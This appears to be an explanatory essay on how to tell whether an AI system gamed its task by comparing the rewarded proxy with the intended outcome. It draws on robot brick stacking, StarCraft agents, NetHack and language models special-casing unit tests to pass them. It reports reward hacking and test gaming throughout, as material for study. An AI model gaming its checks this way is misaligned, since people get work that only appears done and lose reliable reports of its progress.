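# Judging whether an AI system gamed its task by comparing the measured proxy with the intended outcome

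## What the test compares

Specification gaming is a failure in which an AI system does well on the measure people set for it without producing the result they wanted. It can occur in training, where the system learns to increase a number, and in testing, where it receives a score. In both cases the number stands in for something harder to measure, so a high score doesn't guarantee the wanted result. One common way to judge whether a system gamed its task is the divergence test, which counts behaviour as gaming if it satisfies the measure but the wanted result is missing. Applying the test takes more judgement than its wording suggests, mostly because someone has to specify the wanted result before anyone can tell whether it is missing.

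### The vocabulary of reward

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that grades the current situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their builders, uses the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug.

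The *reward function* is the rule that turns states and actions into that number. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's basic concepts, gives the formula as $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where the reward at step $t$ depends on the current state of the world, the agent's action, and the next state. An engineer might set the reward at +1 for a mug in the sink and −5 for a broken mug. The formula doesn't include what the engineer hoped for, so a mug that lands in the sink on top of the wine glasses still earns +1.

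A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The robot's policy would typically be a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Many policies involve chance, so the robot may behave differently from one evening to the next, and someone who watches only one evening may miss what it usually does.

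The *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects over an episode, or one run of the task. If a robot earns 1 for each mug it puts in the sink and loses 5 for each mug it breaks, putting three in the sink and breaking a fourth gives a return of 3 − 5 = −2. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the ways an episode might go. Engineers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. For example, a robot might get a single reward of 1 once its camera detects no clutter on the floor, with $\gamma$ set to 0.99. Shoving everything under the sofa takes 10 steps and gives a return of about 0.90, while carrying each thing to its place takes 100 steps and gives about 0.37, so training will favour shoving everything under the sofa.

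Clutter in view of the camera is a *proxy*, the quantity that the engineer measures and rewards in place of what the household wants. The *intended outcome* is the state of the world people want to bring about, in this case a house with everything where it belongs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that the policy optimises the reward the designer implemented, whatever the designer had in mind.

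Researchers sometimes reward a proxy because the intended outcome is too rare for an agent to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the depths and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when an agent does this, but agents succeed so seldom that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually reward the game score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

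In other cases, such as what makes a good chatbot answer, nobody can write the outcome down. Developers instead collect human judgements of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its score as the reward. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes that score as at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users. Lambert also distinguishes the resulting problem from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A chatbot that learns to write long, confident answers because they score well does improve its score on new questions as well as old ones, but the score was an imperfect measure from the start.

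### The definition from 2020

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, defined the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The divergence test requires a judge to establish both parts of this definition. When the specification is measured by a number, the first part means that the proxy is high. The second part requires evidence about what happened in the world, which the score can't provide. The definition doesn't require that the system meant to cheat or was aware of a flaw, and it doesn't specify how large the shortfall must be.

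Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the reward function, the training environment and any shaping rewards (extra rewards for intermediate progress). A simulated walker that uses a physics bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground is therefore gaming its specification, even if the reward formula has no errors.

In an everyday example, a student copies another student's homework answers instead of learning the material. The proxy is correct answers and the intended outcome is learning, so the copying counts as gaming. If the intended outcome were defined as a correct answer sheet, the same copying would achieve it and would not count as gaming.

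Researchers now use the test in roughly this form to label data. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks and defined a "hacking sample" as a response that earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once they close it. Where the loophole was a hint in the question, they replaced it with a wrong hint and checked whether the model followed it to a wrong answer. This works well because the experimenters can check the intended outcome, a correct answer. Most of the difficulty in applying the test elsewhere comes from lacking such a check.

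Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that their definition does not settle cases by itself. They wrote that a loophole is a good sign to a researcher who builds learning algorithms and uses a game only as a benchmark, because the agent has found a new way to do exactly what the objective specifies, but a defect to someone who wants the task done. They placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with a robot arm that flips a brick it should have stacked at the undesirable end and Move 37, a surprising and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo, at the desirable end. They conceded that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

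A case's position on the spectrum depends on how correct the specification was, not on how strange the solution looks. This helps a little, because it turns attention from the behaviour to the task as the designers set it up. But to say how correct a specification was, a judge needs a standard for what it should have captured, and that standard is again the intended outcome.

### Four possible results

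A system can meet or miss the proxy and can meet or miss the intended outcome, so there are four combinations. The household robot, which is rewarded when the floor looks clear, can produce all four.

| Proxy | Intended outcome | The household robot | What a judge makes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Everything is in its place and the floor looks clear | Success |
| Met | Missed | The floor looks clear because the clutter is under the sofa | Grounds for suspicion |
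| Missed | Met | Everything is in its place, but the camera mistakes the pattern of the rug for toys | A good result marked wrong |
| Missed | Missed | The robot sits behind a jammed door and the toys lie where they were | Plain failure |

The comparison points towards gaming only when the proxy is satisfied but the intended outcome is missing. The robot behind the door did not benefit from any flaw in the measure, while the robot that tidied up lost its reward because of one. AI systems have correct work rejected in this way fairly often. The physics audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses the category "grader error" for correct answers that the automatic evaluator rejects, mainly because its rules do not recognise an equivalent mathematical form. Test suites written by language models can reject correct work much more often. In experiments reported in *Judging Is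 Not Enumerating* (2026), nearly everything such suites accepted was correct, but they accepted only 4–44% of the correct solutions.

Given those figures, most of the honest programs that passed the original score would fail if a judge used one of these suites as the independent check on the outcome. The judge would then wrongly suspect gaming.

The table classifies results, but some researchers also want to catch attempts. *SimHack* (2026) gives a model half a point if its code compiles and three more points if the code passes either the real tests or a weaker check that a planted loophole exposes. Full marks therefore cannot distinguish honest work from gamed work, so the researchers label each sample separately. They count a program as a hack if it solves the problem but also tries the exploit. The table classifies such a program as a success. It is gaming only if people wanted working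 code without tampering. That is reasonable to want, but they then have to include the absence of tampering in the intended outcome.

The suspicious combination, a good proxy score with a poor outcome, does not prove gaming either. The robot may have pushed the toys under the sofa because it cannot tell a toy box from a sofa. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) insist on similar caution about Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can diverge from its target through several mechanisms, and they want evidence of the particular mechanism before anyone names it.

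### Whose measure, and whose intention

People use the label "reward hacking" for two things that a judge has to keep apart.

A model learns to exploit a flawed training reward over the course of training. The reward function gives high marks to behaviour the developers would not have wanted to reward, and training strengthens that behaviour. The test compares the reward function, which is the proxy, with what the developers intended. A transcript of one conversation cannot establish that this happened, because that requires knowing which reward function the model was trained on.

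A model games a task when it cheats on something its instructions ask it to do, whether or not training ever rewarded such cheating. The proxy is a check that the model can see, such as a set of tests its program must pass, and the intended outcome is what the user wants. A transcript may well be enough to judge whether the model gamed the task.

The two often go together, since a model that trained on coding tasks with weak tests may learn to satisfy weak tests and keep doing so for its users. They can also occur separately. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a training reward that went wrong without any cheating on a task. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word.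 In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

No user had set a check that mentioning a goblin could help to pass. The developers may not have missed their intended outcome either, since they wanted playfulness and a joke about goblins is playful. The proxy and the outcome diverge once the outcome is defined as "playful, without a verbal tic", but people tend to think of that condition only after the goblins have become frequent.

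*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which a model learned to game its task without a flawed reward. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with visible tests. One test had a wrong expected answer, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. When a prompt urged the model to pass the tests anyway, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers discarded the cheating answers, inspected the rest by hand, and trained the model to imitate these honest answers without that prompt. On further problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before the training.

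Every final answer in the training data was honest, but the researchers think the model also learned from the reasoning it had written before each answer. Half of those passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The researchers think this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat, and the same training lowered the rate in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before it. Even so, seeing a model cheat does not prove that a reward function once rewarded cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues reached a compatible result using a different method in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained a small model from Anthropic's Claude family on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, with no demonstrations, and its rate of such behaviour rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Some of their criteria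 were loose enough that an innocent answer could meet them, so the exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the change.

Judging a training run requires the reward function and the developers' aims, while judging task gaming requires the instructions, the visible check, and a fair reading of what the user wanted.

### The order of the steps

The order matters, because a judge who watches the behaviour before naming the outcome can pick an outcome that convicts or one that acquits.

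1. Write down exactly what earns the reward or score, working from the implementation. A designer's summary of it will tend to describe the intention.
2. State the intended outcome, say whose it is, and choose how broadly to word it.
3. Find out whether the outcome came about, using evidence other than the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the same advice for engineers, who should log real task metrics separately from the training reward.
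4. Decide how large a gap between proxy and outcome counts.
5. Rule out noise, the effects of picking out high scorers, and honest failure, in which the system simply lacked the skill or made a mistake.
6. Trace the route from the agent's actions to its reward, and see whether the high score depended on the flaw in the measure.
7. Where the system did reach the outcome, but in a way nobody expected, ask whether the outcome as stated was all that people wanted.

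## Writing down what a robot's reward measures

The first step in applying the divergence test is to write down what earns the reward. For a robot that handles objects, a judge can often write down the whole reward, since it is a short formula over a few measured quantities. Engineers label the parts of such a formula "grasp" or "stack", but the program computes heights and distances. A judge who copies only the labels records what the engineers hoped to measure and leaves out what the program actually measures.

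### Heights, distances and thresholds

A simulator stores numbers for every object in the scene, including its position and orientation. Rewards for handling objects usually depend on this object state. The program compares a distance or height with a threshold and gives the reward if the comparison holds.

ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, the documentation for a set of simulated robot exercises, gives a typical example. The task is to pick up an object and move it to a goal position. The program counts a success when the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot's joints have almost stopped moving. Neither condition tests whether the robot picked up the object, although the designers can reasonably assume that it has to hold the object there if the goal is in mid-air.

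Every condition of this kind relies on a belief about how it can be met. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases that Krakovna maintains, includes a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. The owner had assumed that if no bumper was pressed, there was no collision, which is reasonable only while the robot moves forwards.

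Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case with a simulated humanoid. The researchers wanted a wide variety of gaits and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A share of zero seemed unreachable, since the robot would have to walk without that foot ever touching the ground. They then removed the rule that ended a run when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with both feet off the ground almost all the time.

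With a physical robot, somebody also has to measure where the objects are, which adds more assumptions. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) trained robots to stack a red object on a blue one. Their tracking program found the largest patch of each colour in images from three cameras and triangulated its centre. Their reward therefore treated the position of the largest red patch as the position of the red object. They had to fit the gripper with nylon fingertips because rubber from the standard ones rubbed off onto the objects and interfered with the tracking.

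### A reward for stacking bricks

The best-known case of a mistaken assumption comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The DeepMind team trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. In the usual retelling, a red brick goes on top of a blue one. The robot had six joints in its arm and three in its fingers. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

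The simplest reward is 1 for every step in which the bricks are stacked and 0 for every other step. With that reward alone, the arm made no progress because it almost never stacked the bricks by chance, so Popov and colleagues added shaping rewards for getting part of the way.

| Label | What the program checks | Reward per step | Most it can pay in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the red brick | 0.125 | 18.75 |
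| Grasp | The red brick is more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| Stack | The centre of the red brick is inside a box around the place where it would sit on the blue brick | 1 | 150 |

These amounts don't add up within a step. The program pays only for the highest condition that holds:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if stack} \\ 0.25 & \text{if grasp but not stack} \\ 0.125 & \text{if reach but neither of the others} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

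The grasp condition is $b_z > \theta$, where $b_z$ is the height of the red brick above the table and $\theta$ is the threshold. It includes nothing about the hand. Popov and colleagues treated height as evidence of a grasp because they assumed, as they wrote in their table of rewards, that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

They tried three versions of the shaped reward. One rewarded grasping and stacking, and another also rewarded reaching. The fullest version also gave a reward that increased smoothly as the hand got closer to the red brick and the red brick got closer to its place on the blue one. In that version, a step that counted as "grasped" received a reward between 0.25 and 0.5.

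### Three failures, one of them a flip

While designing the components, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures they had not expected:

- The arm took hold of the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking.
- The arm didn't stack the bricks, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.
- The arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping reward, because the program calculated that reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

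The arm fails to stack the bricks even though stacking earns four times as much reward as grasping. Suppose that the red brick, on its way down, spends five steps too low to count as grasped and not yet close enough to count as stacked. The arm loses at most 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 in reward over those steps. Each stacked step afterwards earns 0.75 more than holding the brick in the air, so two of them make up the loss, and the reward as a whole favours stacking. But an arm that is still learning experiences the loss before it has ever experienced the gain, so it may never learn to stack.

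In both of those failures the brick could really be in the hand, so the label "grasp" was true, but it was false when the arm flipped the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify the reference point as the bottom face of the brick. This is an understandable choice, because the underside of an upright brick rests on the table at height zero, and if it is 3 cm up, there are 3 cm of air beneath the brick. Once the arm turns the brick over, the underside is on top, and its height equals the height of the brick even though the brick is still resting on the table.

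*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a very similar, earlier case from 2008. A researcher bred virtual creatures for jumping and scored them by the height of whichever block started closest to the ground. The creatures developed a long vertical pole and flipped over.

In the brick case, the program gave a fixed reward whenever the brick's underside was above about 3 cm. The formula in the paper gives a fixed grasping reward for any height above $\theta$, and the entry in Krakovna's list likewise describes a reward for getting the bottom face above a certain threshold. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in their 2020 post that the agent received reward "for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as if a higher face earned more. If so, it would be puzzling that the arm stopped after flipping the brick, because it could have earned more by lifting the upturned brick or setting it on top of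 the blue one. With a fixed reward, extra height adds nothing, and turning the brick over on the table earns as much as lifting it.

### What the flip was worth

A flipped brick earns 0.25 per step, so even if the arm flipped it immediately, the return for a 150-step episode would be at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. Under the fullest version of the reward, a "grasped" step can earn up to 0.5, which raises the maximum to 75, but the arm would reach that only with the brick in exactly the right place.

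Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stacked the bricks robustly. Flipping can't produce a return that high. In the two versions without the smooth payments, an arm that keeps the bricks stacked for $s$ steps and earns the grasping reward in all the others gets $s + 0.25(150 - s)$. This exceeds 100 only if $s$ is more than 83, so the bricks must be stacked for over half the episode.

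The flip therefore satisfied one component of the reward but scored poorly overall, so the verdict depends on which of these a judge writes down as the proxy. If the proxy is the total return, the flipping arm scored badly and also failed to stack the bricks, which is closer to a plain failure than to gaming. If the proxy is the grasping reward, the arm satisfied it completely without holding a brick, and the familiar description of the case as specification gaming is right.

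An arm that lifts the brick properly and holds it in the air until time runs out also collects 0.25 a step and leaves nothing stacked on the blue brick. Someone who cares only about stacking has no reason to treat it differently from the arm that flips the brick, since both get the same score and neither stacks anything. A judge can distinguish them only by checking the smaller outcome, whether the robot has hold of the brick. A graph of returns wouldn't show the difference. Under the version that rewarded reaching, grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp but got no further, and a curve that levels off near 37.5 looks the same whether the arm is holding the brick or has flipped it.

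Popov and colleagues don't report which version of the reward produced the flip, how often it happened or what return it earned. They mention it as a fault they encountered during design. In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, their final policies succeeded 99.2% of the time at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a brick already in the hand, and 95.5% at the full task.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and gives the agent only the change, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, when it moves to the next state $s'$. If $\Phi$ is 0.25 when the brick is up and 0 when it is down, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the arm receives 0.25 when the brick goes up and loses 0.25 if it comes down again. The total is 0.25 however long the brick stays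 up, whereas the reward in the brick task could total 37.5.

The difference matters most when an agent can get more reward from shaping than from reaching the goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that went round in circles hitting the same three targets scored on average 20% more than human players, without finishing the race. In the brick task, stacking still gave the most reward, so flipping the brick was a point where learning could get stuck. More training or better exploration might have got past it, but would not have fixed the boat's behaviour.

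### Paying only for the result

Popov and colleagues found a way to train the arm without shaping rewards. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so many episodes began with the brick close to its place. The arm then learned the full task from only the reward for stacking, within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Because grasping was not rewarded, flipping the brick earned no reward. The method requires a controller or a human demonstrator who can already stack the bricks.

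OpenAI took the same position when it released a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward is −1 for each step until the robot reaches the goal, within some tolerance, and 0 once it has. OpenAI also included a version with shaping, but encouraged everyone to use the plain one because it considered that more realistic for robotics.

Even a plain reward has to measure something. One of these tasks is to push a block across a table to a target. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the goal is three coordinates for the block's final position, and the program stores the block's current position in the same form. Neither includes the table. *Specification Gaming Examples* has a 2018 entry about an arm that got the block to the target by moving the table. The arm had trained on this task with hindsight experience replay, a method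 that learns from failed attempts by treating wherever the block ended up as if it had been the goal.

The evidence for this is thin. The entry is a single sentence citing a report on the software's issue tracker, and Boing Boing repeated it in nearly the same words. Neither explains how the arm moved the table or how often. But under the formula, moving the table would increase the reward, because the program compares positions in the room, and a block's position changes when the table under it moves.

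Whether this is gaming depends on what the target was for. If the target stood for a mark on the table, the mark moved with the block, so the block is no closer to it. If someone wanted the block at a certain spot in the room, such as under a camera, the block is where they wanted it. The program computes the same reward in both cases.

### Adding conditions

The obvious repair is to add conditions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the blue brick's top face. Flipping the red brick fails the first condition, and holding it upright off to one side fails the second. An arm that presses the red brick into place and never lets go passes both. Whether that matters depends on what "stacked" should mean, which the conditions don't settle.

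In their stacking condition, Popov and colleagues measured the red brick's position relative to the blue brick, in coordinates that turn with the blue brick, because the blue brick could move freely. The condition therefore still refers to the right place if the arm knocks the blue brick across the table, a protection the block-pushing task lacked. But it checks only the position of the red brick's centre. It doesn't require the brick to be the right way up or the hand to have released it.

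Lee and colleagues, also at DeepMind, returned to stacking four years later with objects of many shapes, and remarked that a stack is "surprisingly difficult to define" for automatic evaluation. On the physical robots, their program paid 1 when three conditions held together:

$$z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{bottom}} > 2.5\ \text{cm}, \qquad d_{\text{horizontal}} < 3\ \text{cm}, \qquad f < 30$$

The first compares the heights of the two objects' centres, and the second requires the centres to be nearly in line. The third requires the robot to let go, using the gripper reading $f$, which runs from 0 (open) to 255 (closed). To count as successful, an attempt also had to have the stack in place at the end of the episode, which excluded cases where the red object was briefly above the blue one and then fell off.

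This closes the gap that the earlier formula left around letting go, but others remain. The tracker didn't measure which way an object was facing. The reward also set no upper limit on the red object's height, because one of the red objects was 15 cm long and its centre could be far above the blue object if it stood on end. The basket also held a green object as a distraction. If the robot put the green object on the blue one and the red object on top of that, all three conditions could hold without red and blue touching. In simulation, where the program can detect contacts, Lee and colleagues required the red object to touch the blue one but not the robot or the basket, which rules out the stack with the green object in the middle.

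For training in simulation they used a longer, shaped reward with five stages: grasping, lifting, hovering, stacking and leaving. Each stage has its own score between 0 and 1, and the program pays for the highest stage that scores above 0.1. Lifting pays at most 0.4 a step and the last stage pays up to 1. The "hover" score depends on the distance $d$ between the red object and a point 4 cm above the centre of the blue one. Beyond a tolerance of 1 cm it is roughly

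$$R_{\text{hover}} = 1 - \tanh^2\!\left(2.18 \cdot \frac{d}{20\ \text{cm}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{2 + R_{\text{hover}}}{5}$$

The published formula doesn't require the red object to be off the floor. If it lies in the basket next to the blue object, 7 cm from that point, $R_{\text{hover}}$ is about 0.59 and the reward is about 0.52. Sliding the red object along the floor until it is beside the blue one therefore earns a higher reward than lifting it into the air somewhere else. Lee and colleagues don't report a robot that did only this, and a finished stack earns nearly twice as much. The gap is still the same kind as in the brick flip, because the label describes an object in the air but an object on the floor can satisfy the measurement.

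Published formulas can also contain simple errors. Lee and colleagues say their stacking stage requires the red object to be within 1 cm of the point 4 cm above the blue one. As printed, the score is zero whenever $z_{\text{top}} - z_{\text{bottom}} + 0.04 > 0.01$ (in metres). A perfect stack gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so it would score zero. The formula is probably missing a pair of brackets, and the code must have been different, since the robots learned to stack. In the fullest reward that Popov and colleagues print, the term for bringing the red brick to the blue one mistakenly uses the position of the fingers instead of the position above the blue brick. Such errors are a good reason to work from the code where it is available.

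Sometimes the reward doesn't measure the object at all. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a physical robot to press a Lego brick, already in its gripper, onto another. They defined the goal as a position and orientation for the hand. They also rewarded pushing downwards, to overcome the friction between the bricks, and accuracy over the last short distance. The robot's inputs included its joint angles, the position of its hand and the forces on it, but not the position of either brick. Measuring the hand works as long as the first brick stays in the gripper and the second doesn't move. Haarnoja and colleagues judged the result by checking whether all four studs were in contact, rather than by the reward, and found that they were in 20 trials out of 20.

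Their experiment also shows what the extra terms are for. They trained a second policy to avoid an obstacle and move towards the target brick, without the shaping term for stacking. The policy brought the bricks close together but never joined them in ten attempts. A robot can therefore fail to learn a skill because a term is missing, as well as learn the wrong skill from a careless term.

### Rewards without a formula

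Some outcomes are hard to express in positions and distances, so engineers may have a model judge the scene from pictures. In a 2019 case in *Specification Gaming Examples*, researchers trained an image classifier to distinguish pictures of a finished task from other pictures and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found a peculiar arm movement that raised the probability to 1.0 without the object being on the marker. The classifier's training pictures had not included failures that looked like this.

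A judge can still write down what such a reward measures, but the statement is longer and less satisfying. The reward is the probability that a particular network, trained on a particular set of pictures, assigns to a camera image. The researchers hoped this probability would track whether the object is on the marker. Human judgments can also fail to track the intended outcome, as when a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping it. With a vision-language model, a general model that can answer questions about images, the statement must also include the wording of the question, the choice of frames and the rule that turns an answer into a number.

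Language models can also supply rewards by judging what looks like progress. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in a game, not on a robot, but its lesson applies to both. The researchers trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of progress in NetHack, then used it to train an agent to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, which was unprecedented, but it did so by staying on the first level and killing and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucination makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random, and the game's goal check counted a success when a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle.

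The flaw was in the ordinary, hand-written check, and no one identified a fault in the language model's judgements. Earlier agents had trained against the same check without finding the trick. The researchers suspect that the extra reward helped their agent explore and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a goal check that has been safe for years may fail once someone adds a better source of shaping rewards, so a judge should write down the old check as carefully as the new reward.

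A language model may also write the reward function itself as code. This is easier to judge in some ways, because the judge can read the code line by line, like the formulas above. Labels in the code, such as function names and comments, need the same suspicion, and more if the judge has another model read the code. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In one test, the first model began adding comments that named skills the code didn't involve, and the second model repeated them. A reader could make the same mistake with a function named "is_grasped" that only compares a height with 3 cm.

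## Stating the intended outcome, and how precisely

After writing down the reward, a judge needs a statement of the intended outcome to compare it with. People who set a task usually describe the outcome in a short phrase, such as "stack the bricks" or "win the battle", which leaves out much of what they want. The same behaviour can achieve the outcome under one wording and miss it under another, so careless wording can determine the verdict before anyone has looked at the evidence.

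### Five outcomes for one brick

The people who set the brick-stacking task could have wanted at least five different things. The table applies each of them to the flip and to two other things a robot arm might do: lay the red brick loosely on top of the blue one, or press it firmly into place but only from one starting position.

| Outcome as stated | Flips the red brick on the table | Lays it loosely on the blue brick | Presses it into place, from one starting position |
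|---|---|---|---|
| The red brick's underside is high | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| The red brick is on the blue brick | Missed | Achieved | Achieved |
| The two bricks are joined | Missed | Missed | Achieved |
| The robot can assemble things | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The algorithm can learn to raise a reward | Achieved in part | Achieved, if the reward counts this as a stack | Achieved |

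Krakovna and colleagues describe the desired outcome as the red brick ending up on top of the blue one. Under that wording, flipping the red brick over is gaming and stacking the bricks loosely is a success. If the intended outcome is a tower that a child can pick up, the bricks have to be joined, so a loose stack fails too.

A robot arm that can join the bricks from only one starting position falls short of the outcome "the robot can assemble things" because it hasn't learned enough, not because it exploited anything. Stating a more ambitious outcome therefore exposes more shortfalls, many of them unrelated to gaming.

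The last row doesn't mention bricks, because a researcher who wants to know whether an algorithm learns could use almost any task. Krakovna and colleagues treat both this perspective and that of someone who wants the bricks stacked as legitimate. Even from the researcher's perspective, the flip is only a partial success, because stacking would have earned more reward.

One action can have several true descriptions. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who, by moving his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people who live there, because someone has contaminated the water. In Donald Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, lights up a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The person lit the room intentionally but did not alert the prowler intentionally, although these are the same action.

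Anscombe and Davidson asked what a person does on purpose. The divergence test doesn't require the robot arm to have purposes, but whoever applies it must choose which description of the arm's action to use. "Raised the underside", "turned the brick over" and "left the bricks unstacked" are all true of the flip. The arm's movement doesn't determine which of them is the right standard, so the standard has to come from what the people who set the task wanted.

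### Winning a battle by leaving it

A case from the war game StarCraft II shows how much can depend on this choice. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark of small battles between two armies, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. To win, the agents have to control their units precisely and coordinate their attacks. Dharna and colleagues include an account of the benchmark's early days by Jakob Foerster, who helped develop it.

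In the first experiments without shaping rewards, the reward rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to defeat their opponents. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where the agents could control them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and that program did the fighting.

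The agents had learned only how to leave. They achieved the intended outcome if it was "our army wins the battle", but not if it was "the agents learn to fight as a team".

A StarCraft player who only wants to win would have no complaint about the hand-over. Foerster's team, which was evaluating algorithms, objected because the benchmark was supposed to measure coordination and control of units, and the hand-over let agents score well without either. Krakovna and colleagues count loopholes as a good sign in such work, but a loophole is harmless to a test of learning only if finding it takes the ability that the researchers want to test.

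The same benchmark produced another exploit that is much easier to judge. In a version with shaping rewards, the designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that regenerate. Instead of destroying Protoss units when they could, the agents repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. This fails as a way of both fighting and winning, because the agents deliberately leave the enemy undefeated. A judge can be more confident in this verdict than in the one on the hand-over, since it doesn't depend on which of the two outcomes was intended.

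The team fixed the hand-over by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take control. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the case as an exploit of the environment. They say they would have classed it as an exploit of the reward if the team had instead penalised agents when the built-in player took over. The choice of repair changes the category but not the verdict that the agents gamed the task, because they hadn't learned to fight.

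### Too broad and too narrow

An intended outcome can be stated so broadly that every exploit achieves it. One example is "The algorithm finds a way to raise its reward", which an algorithm can achieve by exploiting a flaw in the reward. If the outcome were "Win by any means the software allows", the StarCraft agents would have achieved it, and so would an agent that crashed its opponent's computer.

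The opposite mistake is to write the expected method into the outcome, so that every new method counts as a failure. If DeepMind had asked AlphaGo to win by playing as professionals do, its Move 37 would have counted as a failure. Go players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth.

A statement of the intended outcome sometimes has to include the method. To decide whether it should, a judge can ask whether the people who set the task would accept the same end state if it came about in some other way. A StarCraft player who wants to win would accept help from the built-in program. Foerster's team had good reason to care whether the program or the agents gave the orders, because the battles had no value to them except as evidence about the agents. In the brick-stacking task, someone who needs a tower will accept any grip that produces one,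 and even a tower built by a person. A researcher who wants a robot to learn to stack will also accept any grip, but needs the robot to build the tower.

Sometimes people want a wide but limited range of methods. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and blocks. Dharna and colleagues explain that the designers hoped for creative strategies like those a human player might try, without exploits of flaws in the physics. Barricading themselves in with blocks, as the hiders learned to do, was the kind of strategy the designers wanted, but the seekers also learned to exploit the physics by "surfing" on top of boxes, using a quirk that let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

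This wording works for those two strategies but not for an earlier one. In the first version, the playground had no edges, and the hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. They didn't need a flaw in the physics to do this, and a child in an endless field might well think of it. The designers stopped it by enclosing the space, because a game that the hiders always win gives neither side a reason to develop new strategies. To explain what was wrong with running away, a judge has to add that the intended outcome was a contest, which the designers left out of their description.

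### The letter and the spirit

People often deal with such gaps, usually by distinguishing the letter of a request from its spirit. The psychologists Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues have studied everyday loopholes, such as when a child told to "put the tablet down" lays it on the table and keeps watching. They found that people reliably distinguish this from both obeying and refusing. People also expect loopholes mainly when someone's goals conflict with those of the person asking and refusing openly would have bad consequences.

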